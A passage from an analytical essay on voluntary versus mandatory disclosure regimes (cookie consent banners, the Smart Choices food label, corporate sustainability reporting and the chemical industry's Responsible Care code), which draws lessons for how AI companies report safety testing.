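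Across 23 countries, reject buttons were more common where regulators had brought more cases (a correlation of 0.42), but the link with published guidance was stronger (0.62). Active regulators tend to do both, and the sample is small, so these figures cannot separate the effect of bringing cases from that of publishing guidance. The French sequence is better evidence that fines matter, although one of the study's lead authors works for CNIL.

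Campaigners also had an effect. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb filed complaints about 500 websites that used OneTrust, another large platform. By August, 42% of the problems it had raised were gone. The platforms did much less. Dimova and colleagues found that banners improved at similar rates on websites with and without a platform, and that no major platform moved all its customers to a banner with a reject button. Regulators had mostly pursued the websites, so the platforms had little reason to act.

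Belgium's data protection authority acted against the standard instead. In February 2022 it decided that the consent string was personal data, that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for it, and that the framework violated the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to submit a plan to fix the framework. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it had only written a standard and did not control anyone's data.

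The Brussels appeal court referred the central questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024 that a consent string is personal data when someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that a trade body can be jointly responsible for data handled under its rules, though not automatically for what advertisers do with the data later. In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but reached the same main conclusions and kept the fine. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible for recording people's preferences, but not for the advertising auctions that follow.

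The ruling matters beyond advertising because it means a trade body cannot always avoid responsibility for a compliance standard by saying that its members operate it. But the ruling came seven years after the framework's launch, and the fine was a tiny fraction of Google's.

### Abolish banners or repair them?

Klonick argues that Europe should abolish cookie banners. People cannot read or understand what the banners tell them, so they click to reach the page, and consent becomes a formality. Tracking companies have also moved on from cookies to methods such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its technical characteristics. Her strongest argument is that banners make governments and companies lose interest in rules that would limit tracking itself. Governments can point to a highly visible notice as proof that they have acted, and companies prefer a routine they already know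 how to follow.

The evidence supports much of this. Of 61 people who told Utz and colleagues why they had clicked on a banner, 44 said it annoyed them. A fairer banner would still interrupt people, and someone who clicks "reject" by reflex is no better informed than someone who clicks "accept". The point about fingerprinting is weaker, because the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule covers fingerprinting as well as cookies, regardless of what the banner mentions.

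People who would rather fix cookie banners than abolish them can cite the same experiment. With the boxes unticked by default, almost everyone who made an all-or-nothing choice declined. If regulators enforced that design everywhere, most tracking that depends on consent would lose its legal basis. Supporters of this approach blame authorities for tolerating illegal banners for years, and argue that abolishing banners without new limits on tracking would remove a protection Europe has barely tried. The French case supports enforcement, though slow progress elsewhere shows that a lot of it would be needed.

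Another fix would move the choice into the browser. Nouwens and colleagues suggested settings that would apply on every website and that companies would be legally required to follow, which would also end the interruptions. People may well prefer this, but there is little direct evidence. In *Why AI Shouldn't Decide What We Share with AI*, Vrecar reports that eight of the ten people who tried a prototype preferred it to banners, but all ten were men aged 30 or under.

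California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to treat Global Privacy Control, a browser signal, as an instruction not to sell or share a person's data. In late 2025, Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses, with and without the signal (*One String to Rule Them All*, 2026). Among the sites that used the advertising industry's American consent standards, which resemble the European one, only about 47% recorded that the visitor had opted out when the signal was on.

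Websites often did not pass a visitor's opt-out on to advertising companies. In the researchers' baseline visits, 83% of the advertising companies they identified never received a consent string in either of the industry's formats. Whatever the opt-out method, 29% to 38% of the sites that had loaded tracking pixels (tiny invisible images used to follow visitors) loaded at least as many afterwards. Opting out through a site's own consent software generally passed the choice on better than the browser signal did.

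Not all of this was illegal. The law exempts smaller businesses and lets websites share data with contractors under agreements that researchers cannot see, and some companies may exchange opt-outs in other formats. The results also show signs of progress, since an earlier study found that only 15% of sites using the newer standard recorded the signal correctly in April 2024. But even when a signal is binding, someone evidently still has to check what happens after the website receives it. IAB Tech Lab, the industry body behind the American standards, publishes specifications but no working software, so websites and their suppliers each build their own version.

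In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, that websites let users refuse cookies in a single click and wait at least six months before asking again. The proposed Article 88b would also require websites to respect choices sent automatically by browsers, with an exemption for media companies. Dimova and colleagues support the article because a common signal would be easier for regulators to police than thousands of different banners. When they published in June 2026, it still needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

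The history of cookie banners also suggests that making disclosure compulsory is not enough to fix a failed voluntary scheme. Europe made disclosure compulsory, but companies still controlled the design of their banners, and some left out a reject button. Reject buttons spread after regulators had specified where they must go and fined companies that omitted them. A law that only required AI companies to publish their safety tests would similarly let them choose which tests to run, how to describe the results and whether to delay a release after a bad result.

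## Who sets the passing mark? Nutrition labels on the front of the pack

A 1990 law requires packaged food in the United States to carry a table of nutrients called the Nutrition Facts panel, usually on the back or side. Many shoppers find it confusing, and few have time to do the arithmetic while shopping. Front-of-pack labels are shorter. Some only repeat a few numbers from the panel. Others, such as a tick or a row of stars, rate the food, so somebody has to decide how much sugar or salt is too much.

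### A tick that the companies paid for

By 2007 several American food companies had their own marks for healthier products, including PepsiCo's Smart Spot, Kraft's Sensible Solution and a set of 26 icons from General Mills. *Stumped at the Supermarket* (Armstrong, 2010) describes how the industry tried to replace these with a single mark. The Keystone Center, a nonprofit that mediates policy disputes, brought together manufacturers, retailers, nutrition scientists and health organisations, with federal officials as observers. The group produced Smart Choices, a green tick that appeared in shops in August 2009.

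Food companies paid for almost all of this. They reportedly gave the Keystone Center nearly $700,000 to organise the talks, and fourteen of them spent a combined $1.47 million on developing the programme. Each company using the tick owed $5,000 to $100,000, depending on its sales of labelled products, so the programme earned more when more products passed. Two nonprofits, the American Society for Nutrition and the standards body NSF International, were to check applications. The board had four nutrition experts, four industry representatives and one neutral member.

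The companies seem to have had a veto, despite the apparent balance. In *Smart Choices* (2009), Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the scheme, reproduces an email from an unnamed participant in the talks. The participant wrote that there was plenty of good debate, but "when the companies put their foot down, that was it", and gave three examples: sugar in cereals, whole grains in bread, and whether added vitamins should count. An anonymous email is weak evidence by itself, but a letter in *DeLauro Calls for FDA Investigation into “Smart Choices” Labeling* (2009), from Rosa DeLauro's office, shows that the published criteria favoured the companies on all three points. Cereals could be 40% sugar, grain products needed no whole grain, and products could qualify if manufacturers added cheap nutrients.

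### How Froot Loops passed

To earn the tick, a product had to stay under limits for fat, saturated fat, trans fat, cholesterol, sodium and added sugar. Most products also had to supply at least 10% of the recommended daily amount of one useful nutrient, such as calcium or vitamin C, or half a serving of a recommended food, such as fruit or whole grain. The programme adjusted these rules for each of nineteen product categories.

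The usual limit for added sugar was 25% of calories. Kellogg's Froot Loops had 12 grams of added sugar in a 110-calorie serving. Sugar supplies 4 calories per gram, so it accounted for 48 of the 110 calories, or 44%. The usual limit would have allowed just under 7 grams.

But breakfast cereals had their own category, separate from other grain foods, with a limit of 12 grams of sugar per serving. Froot Loops had exactly 12 grams. It had less than a gram of fibre, so it presumably passed the second test on its added vitamins.

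Even the 25% limit was generous. The Institute of Medicine's *Front-of-Package Nutrition Rating Systems and Symbols* (2010) traces the figure to a suggestion about the whole diet. People who got more than a quarter of their calories from added sugar tended to run short of some vitamins and minerals. Nobody had established that 25% was a sensible limit for a single food. The World Health Organization, basing its advice on tooth decay, recommended keeping sugar below 10% of calories, which would have allowed Froot Loops less than 3 grams. The Institute of Medicine also observed that designers of such schemes looked for alternative limits when products they wanted to include could not meet the official definition of "low".

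Another weakness of per-serving limits is that manufacturers have some control over serving size. Smart Choices allowed snack foods 240 milligrams of sodium per serving. A snack bar with 260 milligrams would fail, but the same bar made a tenth smaller would pass with no change to its recipe.

### The letter and the suspension

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food labels, wrote to the programme on 19 August 2009 to say that it would be concerned if the criteria were too lax. Newspapers soon found the tick on Froot Loops. In September DeLauro, a Democratic congresswoman from Connecticut, asked the FDA to investigate, and her state's attorney general opened his own inquiry.

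In a letter to the whole industry on 20 October, *Guidance for Industry* (2009), the FDA warned that it would act against front-of-pack labels that were false or misleading, and announced that it was drafting nutritional criteria for them. It also reported research finding that people were less likely to check the Nutrition Facts panel when a package had a label on the front. A lenient tick could therefore leave shoppers worse informed than no tick. The agency said it would consider using its regulatory powers if voluntary action did not produce a common, credible label.

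The letter named no product, but the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told reporters that some foods with the tick were "almost 50 percent sugar" (Perrone, 2009, *Sugar cereals are 'Smart Choices'?*). Three days after the letter, Smart Choices suspended its operations. Kellogg's, Kraft, General Mills, PepsiCo and Unilever soon announced that they would phase out the tick.

Food Processing's *Maybe a Not-So-Smart Choice* reports that Richard Kahn, a member of the programme's board, defended it as "entirely transparent". He said that the criteria were public and that the FDA had attended virtually all the meetings. The criteria were indeed public, which helps to explain why the scheme collapsed so fast. Anyone with a cereal box and the published limits could repeat the calculation. Outsiders could not have done this for several rival schemes, because their formulas were secret.

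### Should every food face the same test?

Roberto, Bragg and colleagues (2011), in *Choosing front-of-package food labelling nutritional criteria*, tested 100 packaged products from the Smart Choices list against a standard that the food industry had not written, and 64 failed. The standard was the Nutrient Profile Model, which the British government uses to decide which foods companies may advertise to children on television. It adds points for calories, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, subtracts points for fruit, vegetables, nuts, fibre and protein, and ignores added vitamins.

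Defenders of Smart Choices could object that the model applies one standard to nearly everything, whereas the tick was meant to help people choose within a category. Someone shopping for margarine will not buy lentils instead, but might pick a healthier margarine. On this view, a universal test is useless in categories where almost every product fails it.

The results partly support this. Only 2 of the 23 fats, oils and spreads passed the British test, and none of the three condiments did. Fats are dense in calories, so it is hard for even a good one to pass under such a model. The sample also left out fresh produce, meat, fish and milk, some of which would have passed easily. The 64% figure therefore probably overstates how lax the programme was as a whole.

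But a separate category doesn't justify the lenient standard for cereals. Five of the 32 cereals in the sample passed the British test, so a breakfast cereal could meet a strict standard. Froot Loops and Cocoa Krispies had some of the worst scores of all. And if a separate category is meant to help people choose between cereals, only the better ones should pass. Frosted Flakes and Reduced Sugar Frosted Flakes both had the tick, so it wouldn't have helped a shopper choose between them.

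Separate limits for each product category can work if someone with no stake in the result sets them. The Choices logo, which Unilever launched in the Netherlands in 2006, also has different limits for each product group, but independent scientists set them. A seller that sets its own limit, as AI companies do with their danger thresholds, is tempted to set it just above its current product's level.

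Nestle also objects that a category-based tick on baked crisps may be accurate, since they are better than fried ones, and still persuade people to eat more crisps. The evidence on this is mixed. Roberto, Shivaram and colleagues (2012), in *The Smart Choices front-of-package nutrition label*, gave 216 adults in Connecticut a sugary cereal for breakfast, from a box with or without the tick. People poured and ate about the same amount either way. Because the label printed the calories per serving, about 61% of those who saw it knew the number, compared with 35% of the rest. An earlier experiment they cite, however, found that the tick made a frozen chicken dinner seem healthier than it was.

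### Facts Up Front and the federal label

In 2011 the trade associations for food manufacturers and supermarkets introduced Facts Up Front, a row of small boxes showing the calories, saturated fat, sodium and sugar in a serving. It had no passing mark, so nobody could accuse the companies of setting one too low. That December the FDA sent the associations a letter of "enforcement discretion", meaning it would hold off enforcing some labelling rules against the scheme.

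An expert panel had meanwhile recommended a more demanding scheme in the National Academies' *Front-of-Package Nutrition Rating Systems and Symbols* (2012). It was a points system in which a food with too much added sugar could not earn any points.

A number copied from the back of the pack is hard to distort, but shoppers have to judge whether it is high, and many can't. *Front-of-package nutrition labeling*, a guide from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that campaigns for mandatory labels, reports that only 57% of American adults know how to tell when a food is high in a nutrient.

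The FDA later tested eight designs of three kinds: labels modelled on Facts Up Front, labels that rated each nutrient "low", "medium" or "high", and labels that appeared only on foods high in a particular nutrient. Participants had to pick out the healthiest and least healthy products quickly and answer questions about their contents. They generally did best with a black-and-white box that used the "low", "medium" and "high" ratings.

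In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the agency proposed to make that box compulsory. It would cover saturated fat, sodium and added sugar. The government would set the thresholds, with 5% or less of the recommended daily limit counting as low and 20% or more as high. The current daily limit for added sugar is 50 grams, so the 12 grams with which Froot Loops qualified for a green tick in 2009 would be 24% of the limit and labelled "high".

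CSPI criticises the FDA for testing what people understood but not what they bought. The agency was worried about its legal authority to consider behaviour. CSPI prefers warning labels that appear only on foods high in a nutrient, and cites a 2021 review of experiments in which these mostly improved what people chose to buy more than traffic-light designs did.

The proposal is still not law. The FDA had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, according to Covington's *Implications of the Trump Administration's First Unified Agenda* (2025). *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition* (Crawford, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he wanted to overhaul front-of-pack labels to help people avoid ultra-processed food. The federal agenda published in July still listed a final rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Summer So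 Far* (2026).

On 2 December the administration released a draft definition of ultra-processed food, based on ingredients such as artificial dyes and sweeteners. Kennedy suggested that the definition could inform future labels (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*). Susan Mayne, a former FDA official, sees no reason why the agency could not have finished the nutrition label first. She expects a compulsory "ultra-processed" warning to face years of litigation, because the US constitution limits the government's power to make companies say things about their own products (*New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*, 2026).

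Seventeen years ago, the FDA threatened to regulate if the industry could not agree on a credible label. The threat ended a bad scheme within days, but it has not yet led to a good replacement, and American companies still decide whether to put a label on the front of the pack.

### Stars for the products that earn them

Australia and New Zealand made their label voluntary but did not let industry set the passing mark. Their Health Star Rating, launched in 2014, gives packaged food between half a star and five stars. Companies calculate the score with a government formula, but they can choose which products carry the stars.

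Companies have mostly put stars on products that score well. A missing rating should make shoppers suspicious, as in Grossman's example of the apple seller, but when most products have no stars, shoppers can't easily tell a company that is hiding a bad score from one that never joined. Smart Choices had the same problem. ConAgra planned to put the tick on brands such as Healthy Choice, whose name already presented it as healthy.

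The two countries' food ministers set a target for 50% of eligible products to carry stars by November 2023 and 70% by November 2025. At the first deadline, only about a third did. In 2024 the ministers asked their joint standards agency to begin preparing for a possible mandatory scheme.

### Changing the recipe

A label can improve diets even if few people read it, as long as it leads manufacturers to change their recipes. Suppose a cereal has 12 grams of sugar per serving. If a label persuades one buyer in ten to switch to a cereal with 6 grams, average sugar per serving falls by 0.6 grams. If the manufacturer instead cuts the recipe to 11 grams to avoid a bad rating, the average falls by 1 gram, and people who never look at labels benefit too, though some may add sugar themselves.

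The designers of Smart Choices expected manufacturers to "renovate" products to earn the tick (Lupton, Balentine and colleagues, 2010, *The Smart Choices front-of-package nutrition labeling program*). But a passing mark gives a company a reason to change a recipe only if the product misses it. Froot Loops already met the mark, so Kellogg's had no need to cut the cereal's sugar.

Trade associations often cite counts of reformulated products. In 2009 the Grocery Manufacturers Association put the count at 10,000, but that figure doesn't show how much the recipes changed or whether labels contributed to the changes. According to CSPI, studies show that front-of-pack labels can prompt manufacturers to offer healthier food, though its guide does not include the size of the effect.

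The best-known compulsory scheme is Chile's. Since June 2016, it has required foods high in calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat to carry a black octagon for each excess. CSPI says such warnings lead people to buy healthier food, and considers the real-world evidence for traffic-light labels weaker. But the octagons' effect in Chile is hard to separate from that of the rest of the law, which also restricted advertising to children and banned the labelled foods from schools.

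The octagons also give manufacturers a strong reason to change their recipes. A company whose product exceeds a limit can avoid the label only by changing the product, since leaving it off is illegal. A voluntary logo, such as the Dutch Choices logo, offers a weaker incentive. A company whose product narrowly misses the criteria may improve it to earn the logo, but a maker of very sugary cereal can ignore the scheme and sell its product without a warning label.

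## What does the report leave out? Voluntary sustainability reporting

In a sustainability report, a company describes its effects on the environment, its workers and its neighbours. The report can run to more than 300 pages, and readers rarely have a second document to check it against, whereas anyone can check the few numbers on a front-of-pack label against the table on the back. Companies can therefore leave things out with little risk that anyone will notice. To find the gaps, researchers have compared the reports with news coverage and estimates of each company's pollution, and have used software to analyse the reports' wording.

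### The standards and their readers

Three voluntary standards have shaped many of these reports. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a nonprofit founded in 1997, publishes a long list of indicators for companies to report on, such as spills, injuries and fines. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a questionnaire about their emissions and scores their answers. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which an international body of financial regulators set up in 2015, recommended that companies explain how climate change could affect their business. Its recommendations covered governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

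The main readers of sustainability reports are investors, campaigners and the firms that sell investors ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Few shoppers read the reports. By 2020, 3,038 investors with over $100 trillion in assets had signed a commitment to use ESG information, according to *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022).

In theory, such readers should make selective disclosure unprofitable, because they have money at stake and many already distrust the reports. *The quality of sustainability reports and impression management* (Diouf and Boiral, 2017) reports that the practitioners it studied tended to think companies used the reports to highlight good results and obscure bad ones. But even a reader as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer can't penalise an omission without knowing that something is missing. An investor who reads a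 mining company's 200-page report may not know that a spill took place, and so can't tell that the report omits it.

### Checking reports against the news

Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra*, examined 23 reports that should have been among the best. They were energy and mining companies' reports for 2007, and all had GRI's top grade of A or A+. Companies with that grade were supposed to address all the core indicators and follow GRI's principle of balance, which required them to cover "positive and negative aspects of the organization's performance". Outside auditors had checked most of the reports.

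Boiral's team then searched newspapers, court and government documents, and campaigners' websites for harmful events involving the same companies in the same year. They counted an event only if at least two independent sources mentioned it and it fell under a GRI indicator. They found 116 events and checked whether the company's report mentioned each one.

The companies had clearly reported 10% of the events, left out 54%, and mentioned the remaining 36% or so in a vague, incomplete or distorted way. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that 90% "were not reported", because that figure includes events the companies did mention.

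BP disclosed a $12 million fine it had paid in Alaska. But Shell, which had the most omissions, did not mention that the French competition authority had accused it of colluding with other oil companies over the price of kerosene on Réunion. Teck Cominco's Red Dog mine in Alaska was, by the federal regulator's count, the largest toxic polluter in the United States. In 2007, local residents announced plans to sue over more than 770 violations of environmental rules. The company's report left out the violations and said the mine's releases were "not pollution in the conventional sense" because almost all of them were piles of carefully managed rock.

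That explanation may have some merit, and Boiral counted accusations as well as proven offences. A company might reasonably hesitate to publicise a lawsuit it expects to win. Still, it could have mentioned the case and denied the charge, as GRI's rules implied it should. Boiral also chose two industries with unusually serious problems, so his percentages probably don't apply to, say, software companies or banks.

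The reports also look better than they were because the team could find only events that somebody outside the company had already made public, and it searched only in English, French and Spanish, although the sample included companies from Korea, Russia and Brazil. If a company had kept a toxic leak secret, the test would not have counted its omission from the report. Anyone who checks an AI company's system card against press reports will likewise miss incidents that the press never covered.

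### Counting indicators and weighing damage

News coverage can show that a company omitted a particular event, but not what share of its total harm it disclosed. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), by Marquis, Toffel and Yanhua Zhou, estimates this share using data from Trucost, a firm that puts a price on companies' environmental damage. The sample covered 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007.

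Trucost estimates how much of each pollutant a company releases and how much of each resource it uses, based on its revenue in each industry. It then multiplies each quantity by an estimated cost to society per unit, such as $31 for a tonne of greenhouse gas. The company's openness can be measured by the share of relevant indicators for which it publishes a worldwide figure, or by the share of its estimated damage that the disclosed indicators account for. Marquis and Toffel subtracted the second share from the first to score selective disclosure.

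In their example, a railway company has 27 relevant indicators and publishes 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 account for only 51% of its damage, the company looks more open than it is, because the five missing indicators cover almost half the harm. Its score is 0.81 minus 0.51, or 0.30. The same calculation would expose an AI system card that listed twenty harmless test results and left out the worrying one, if people could agree on how to weight the tests.

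The average score in the sample was −0.10, which means the typical company did not hide its worst figures. The indicators it published covered slightly more of its damage than their number would suggest. The score measures how misleading the selection is, not how much the company disclosed, so a company that published nothing scored zero, the same as one that published everything.

More damaging companies tended to have lower scores, meaning they were less selective. A one-standard-deviation increase in estimated damage was associated with a score about 0.1 lower, nearly half the standard deviation of the scores. The link was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person, stronger civil liberties and closer ties to the rest of the world. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange were also less selective.

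Marquis and Toffel argue that heavy polluters expect campaigners and journalists to check up on them, especially where there are many of them and they can speak freely. The pattern fits, but some of it may come from how the score works. Greenhouse gases account for most of the damage from making steel or cement, so a steelmaker that publishes only its carbon emissions gets a very good score while leaving out everything else. Marquis and Toffel controlled for broad industry groups, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. Neither the number of environmental groups nor the strength of civil liberties had a detectable effect on the average company. If scrutiny does work, it seems to work mainly on companies that already expect to be targets.

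Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, propose that reporting programmes tailor their requirements to the setting a company operates in. A programme with limited resources could, for instance, demand independent checks from companies that face little scrutiny at home and ask less of those already subject to strict listing rules.

### Measuring vague promises

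A report can also cover the right topics but commit the company to almost nothing. For *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to recognise passages on climate risk and sort them by the TCFD's categories. They applied it to documents from companies that had publicly endorsed the task force's recommendations, and concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk. Companies often rearranged information they already had to fit the framework, and favoured the categories that required the least material disclosure. For example, describing the committee that oversees climate risk reveals much less than publishing an estimate of future losses.

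Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) then studied companies' promises in *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*. They analysed 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large firms in developed countries. The model separated precise climate commitments, such as cutting emissions by 30% by a given year, from imprecise ones, such as working towards a greener future. They measured cheap talk as the share of commitments that were imprecise.

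By this measure, cheap talk rose by nearly 80% over the decade and was more common among companies that took part in voluntary frameworks such as the TCFD, according to *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Altiorem's summary of the research. Of the initiatives studied, only targeted engagement, in which the investor alliance Climate Action 100+ singled out companies for pressure, was associated with less cheap talk.

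The results show that signing up to a voluntary framework is poor evidence that a company's promises are precise. They don't prove that endorsing the TCFD makes companies vaguer, because many were making climate promises for the first time, and first promises are probably vaguer than later ones. Investors are likely to get more precise promises by asking a named company for a number, and asking again the next year, than by issuing a general invitation to report. However, the investors studied may have targeted companies that were about to become more specific anyway.

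### Professional readers disagree

Specialists who study the reports often reach different conclusions about the same company, which suggests that the reports don't give a clear picture. Berg and colleagues compared the scores that six leading ESG raters gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

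To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement. One rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by how many quit, and another by how many sue. Differences in which topics the raters covered accounted for 38%, and differences in how heavily they weighted each topic for only 6%. Investors therefore couldn't solve the problem by agreeing on which topics matter most, because the raters would still measure the same topics differently.

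The ratings also showed a halo effect. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with the same rater in the others, which suggests that the rater's general impression of the company influenced the detailed scores.

Gaps in company reports only partly explain the problems with ESG ratings. "Good social performance" is much harder to define than the chance that a borrower will default, and raters draw on many sources besides the reports. But companies have broad discretion over what they publish, under competing and often voluntary standards, so raters have to build their scores from inconsistent material. A conflict of interest is a less likely explanation than for credit ratings, because investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas borrowers pay for their own credit ratings.

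Disagreement among raters also weakens the last step of the disclosure chain. If a company spends money on safer working conditions and one rater raises its score while another lowers it, managers learn little about what investors want and have less reason to improve further.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against forcing all raters to use one formula. They think the scores contain some useful information despite the noise, and that a single official score would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. It makes more sense to standardise what companies report and let raters compete over how to interpret it, which is why *Aggregate Confusion* recommends that regulators consider harmonising disclosure.

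### When carbon reporting became compulsory

Greenhouse gas emissions are among the easiest items to standardise in a sustainability report, because companies can calculate them from the fuel they burn and add them up in tonnes. The best evidence on whether a legal duty to report changes what companies do also comes from emissions reporting.

For financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013, the UK required its listed companies to publish their total emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about a hundred listed companies in other EU countries that had no such duty. It used 2009 to 2018 data from the EU's carbon trading system, which already required factories to report their emissions and have an outsider verify the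 figures. Emissions were therefore measured the same way before and after the law.

The law's estimated effect is how much more British companies' emissions fell than the other companies' did. The difference was about 8%, with no significant change in the companies' gross margins.

The law revealed little new information. Each factory's emissions were already in a public register, though a reader would have had to work out which factories belonged to each company and add up their emissions. More than two-thirds of the British companies already answered CDP's voluntary questionnaire, which had no binding reporting standards. The law seems to have had an effect that voluntary reporting had not, because it required a single comparable figure in a document that investors read.

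But 24 companies is a small group, and anything else that affected them differently from their European counterparts after 2013 could have contributed. Downar and colleagues removed the most obvious rival explanation by excluding power producers, which had begun to pay an extra British carbon charge that year. They could not rule out that companies had moved some emissions outside Europe, or that the law's other reporting requirements had contributed.

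The estimates also vary. The estimated fall was 14% to 18% in an earlier version of Downar and colleagues' study, and about 16% in Jouvenot and Krueger's *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2019). Emissions fell in all of these studies, but 8% is not a precise measure of how much.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required large industrial plants to measure their emissions since 2010 and first published the figures in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American plants with Canadian ones, which faced similar economic conditions and had been publishing their emissions for years. After the EPA published the figures, American plants' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of the Canadian plants.

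Cheap natural gas from fracking might have caused some of the reductions, because gas produces less carbon dioxide than oil or coal, so Tomar controlled for regional gas prices. He also checked whether companies had moved production abroad, which is unlikely because the reductions were concentrated in industries such as cement, where moving is difficult. Plants were probably not just producing less, because emissions per unit of output seem to have fallen by about 7%. However, this result was not statistically significant once he included all his controls.

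The two-year gap before publication allowed Tomar to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. He estimated what the plants had emitted in 2008 and 2009, and found no significant fall when they began reporting privately to the EPA. Emissions fell only after the figures became public. The earlier emissions are estimates, so this evidence is weaker than the main result, but it counts against the idea that companies will reduce a harm once they have measured it.

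Tomar found no strong evidence that investors, customers or the general public had pushed the plants to act. Few in these groups had shown much interest in the scheme. When the EPA proposed the rule, it received 766 letters about the part on fuel combustion, most from manufacturers who thought it demanded too much. Environmental advocates sent seven and investors sent none.

The plants' managers seem to have been the most important readers. Plants that emitted more than their competitors for the same output made larger cuts, and differences within industries shrank by 20% to 31%. The effect was also larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, perhaps because companies there were more worried about future laws. Managers would have found it much harder to compare their plants with competitors' under a voluntary scheme, because the dirtiest plants could have stayed out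 and the others could have chosen which figures to publish.

A compulsory scheme can also leave things out, because somebody has to decide who must report. The EPA's programme generally covers plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller, 2024) describes research by Muller, Lavender Yang and Pierre Jinghong Liang on how the programme affected power stations. Stations that had to report cut their emission rates by 7%, but the researchers found no reduction across whole companies. Companies that owned both covered and exempt stations appear to have shifted emissions to the exempt ones, so the public figures improved with little or no benefit to the atmosphere.

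### What voluntary reporting built, and where the law stands

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it developed methods that legislators could later adopt. The British law called for "robust and accepted methods" of calculating emissions and recommended that companies use a widely recognised independent standard, rather than setting out its own method. Its distinction between direct emissions and those from purchased energy comes from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which an environmental research institute and a business association first published in 2001. Even Boiral's critique depended on a voluntary standard, since he used GRI's indicators as his list of what the companies should have reported.

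Governments can write reporting rules without voluntary standards to build on. The EPA wrote its own detailed measurement rules, which require some large plants to monitor their emissions continuously. Voluntary standards probably save legislators time and give companies practice, but that is not a reason for the voluntary stage to last decades.

Legal requirements to report do not always last either. The EU passed a directive in 2022 that would have required about 50,000 companies to publish sustainability reports. In December 2025, before most of them had to comply, negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule for listed companies in March 2024, suspended it a month later when opponents sued, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it in court.

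California went further than the federal government. Under a 2023 law, companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state must report their direct emissions and those from purchased energy starting in 2026. They must also report the emissions of their suppliers and customers starting in 2027. A companion law on climate risk reports was due to take effect in January 2026, but a federal appeals court blocked it in November 2025 while it considered a challenge from business groups. In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end mandatory emissions reporting for most of the plants in its programme, including many of the kinds that Tomar had studied.

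## Who joins, and what happens to those who fall short? Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, leaked soon afterwards. The whole industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

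The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. Members promised to tell officials, workers, customers and the public promptly about chemical hazards, to respond to their neighbours' concerns, and to keep reducing waste. Like the AI companies' pledges, the code combined promises about openness with promises about conduct. But a member that kept neither kind of promise faced no explicit penalty in practice.

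### A velvet glove

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

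According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), at first only a consultant who compiled the results knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for full adoption and let one of its committees see the names of lagging members. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure.

The association had some reason to be lenient. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can jointly punish one another, and fines would probably have worried antitrust authorities. A company that objects to a penalty can also quit and stop paying membership fees.

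### Free riders and companies seeking cover

Suppose a clean-up project costs $10 million and improves the industry's reputation enough to earn the industry $50 million, which companies share in proportion to their sales. In an industry of 100 equal companies, the one that pays for the project gets back only $0.5 million. All of them would gain if each carried out one such project, but each would gain more by free-riding on the others' work. A company with 30% of the industry's sales would get back $15 million, so it would pay for the project whatever the others did. That may be why large companies such as Dow and DuPont supported Responsible Care.

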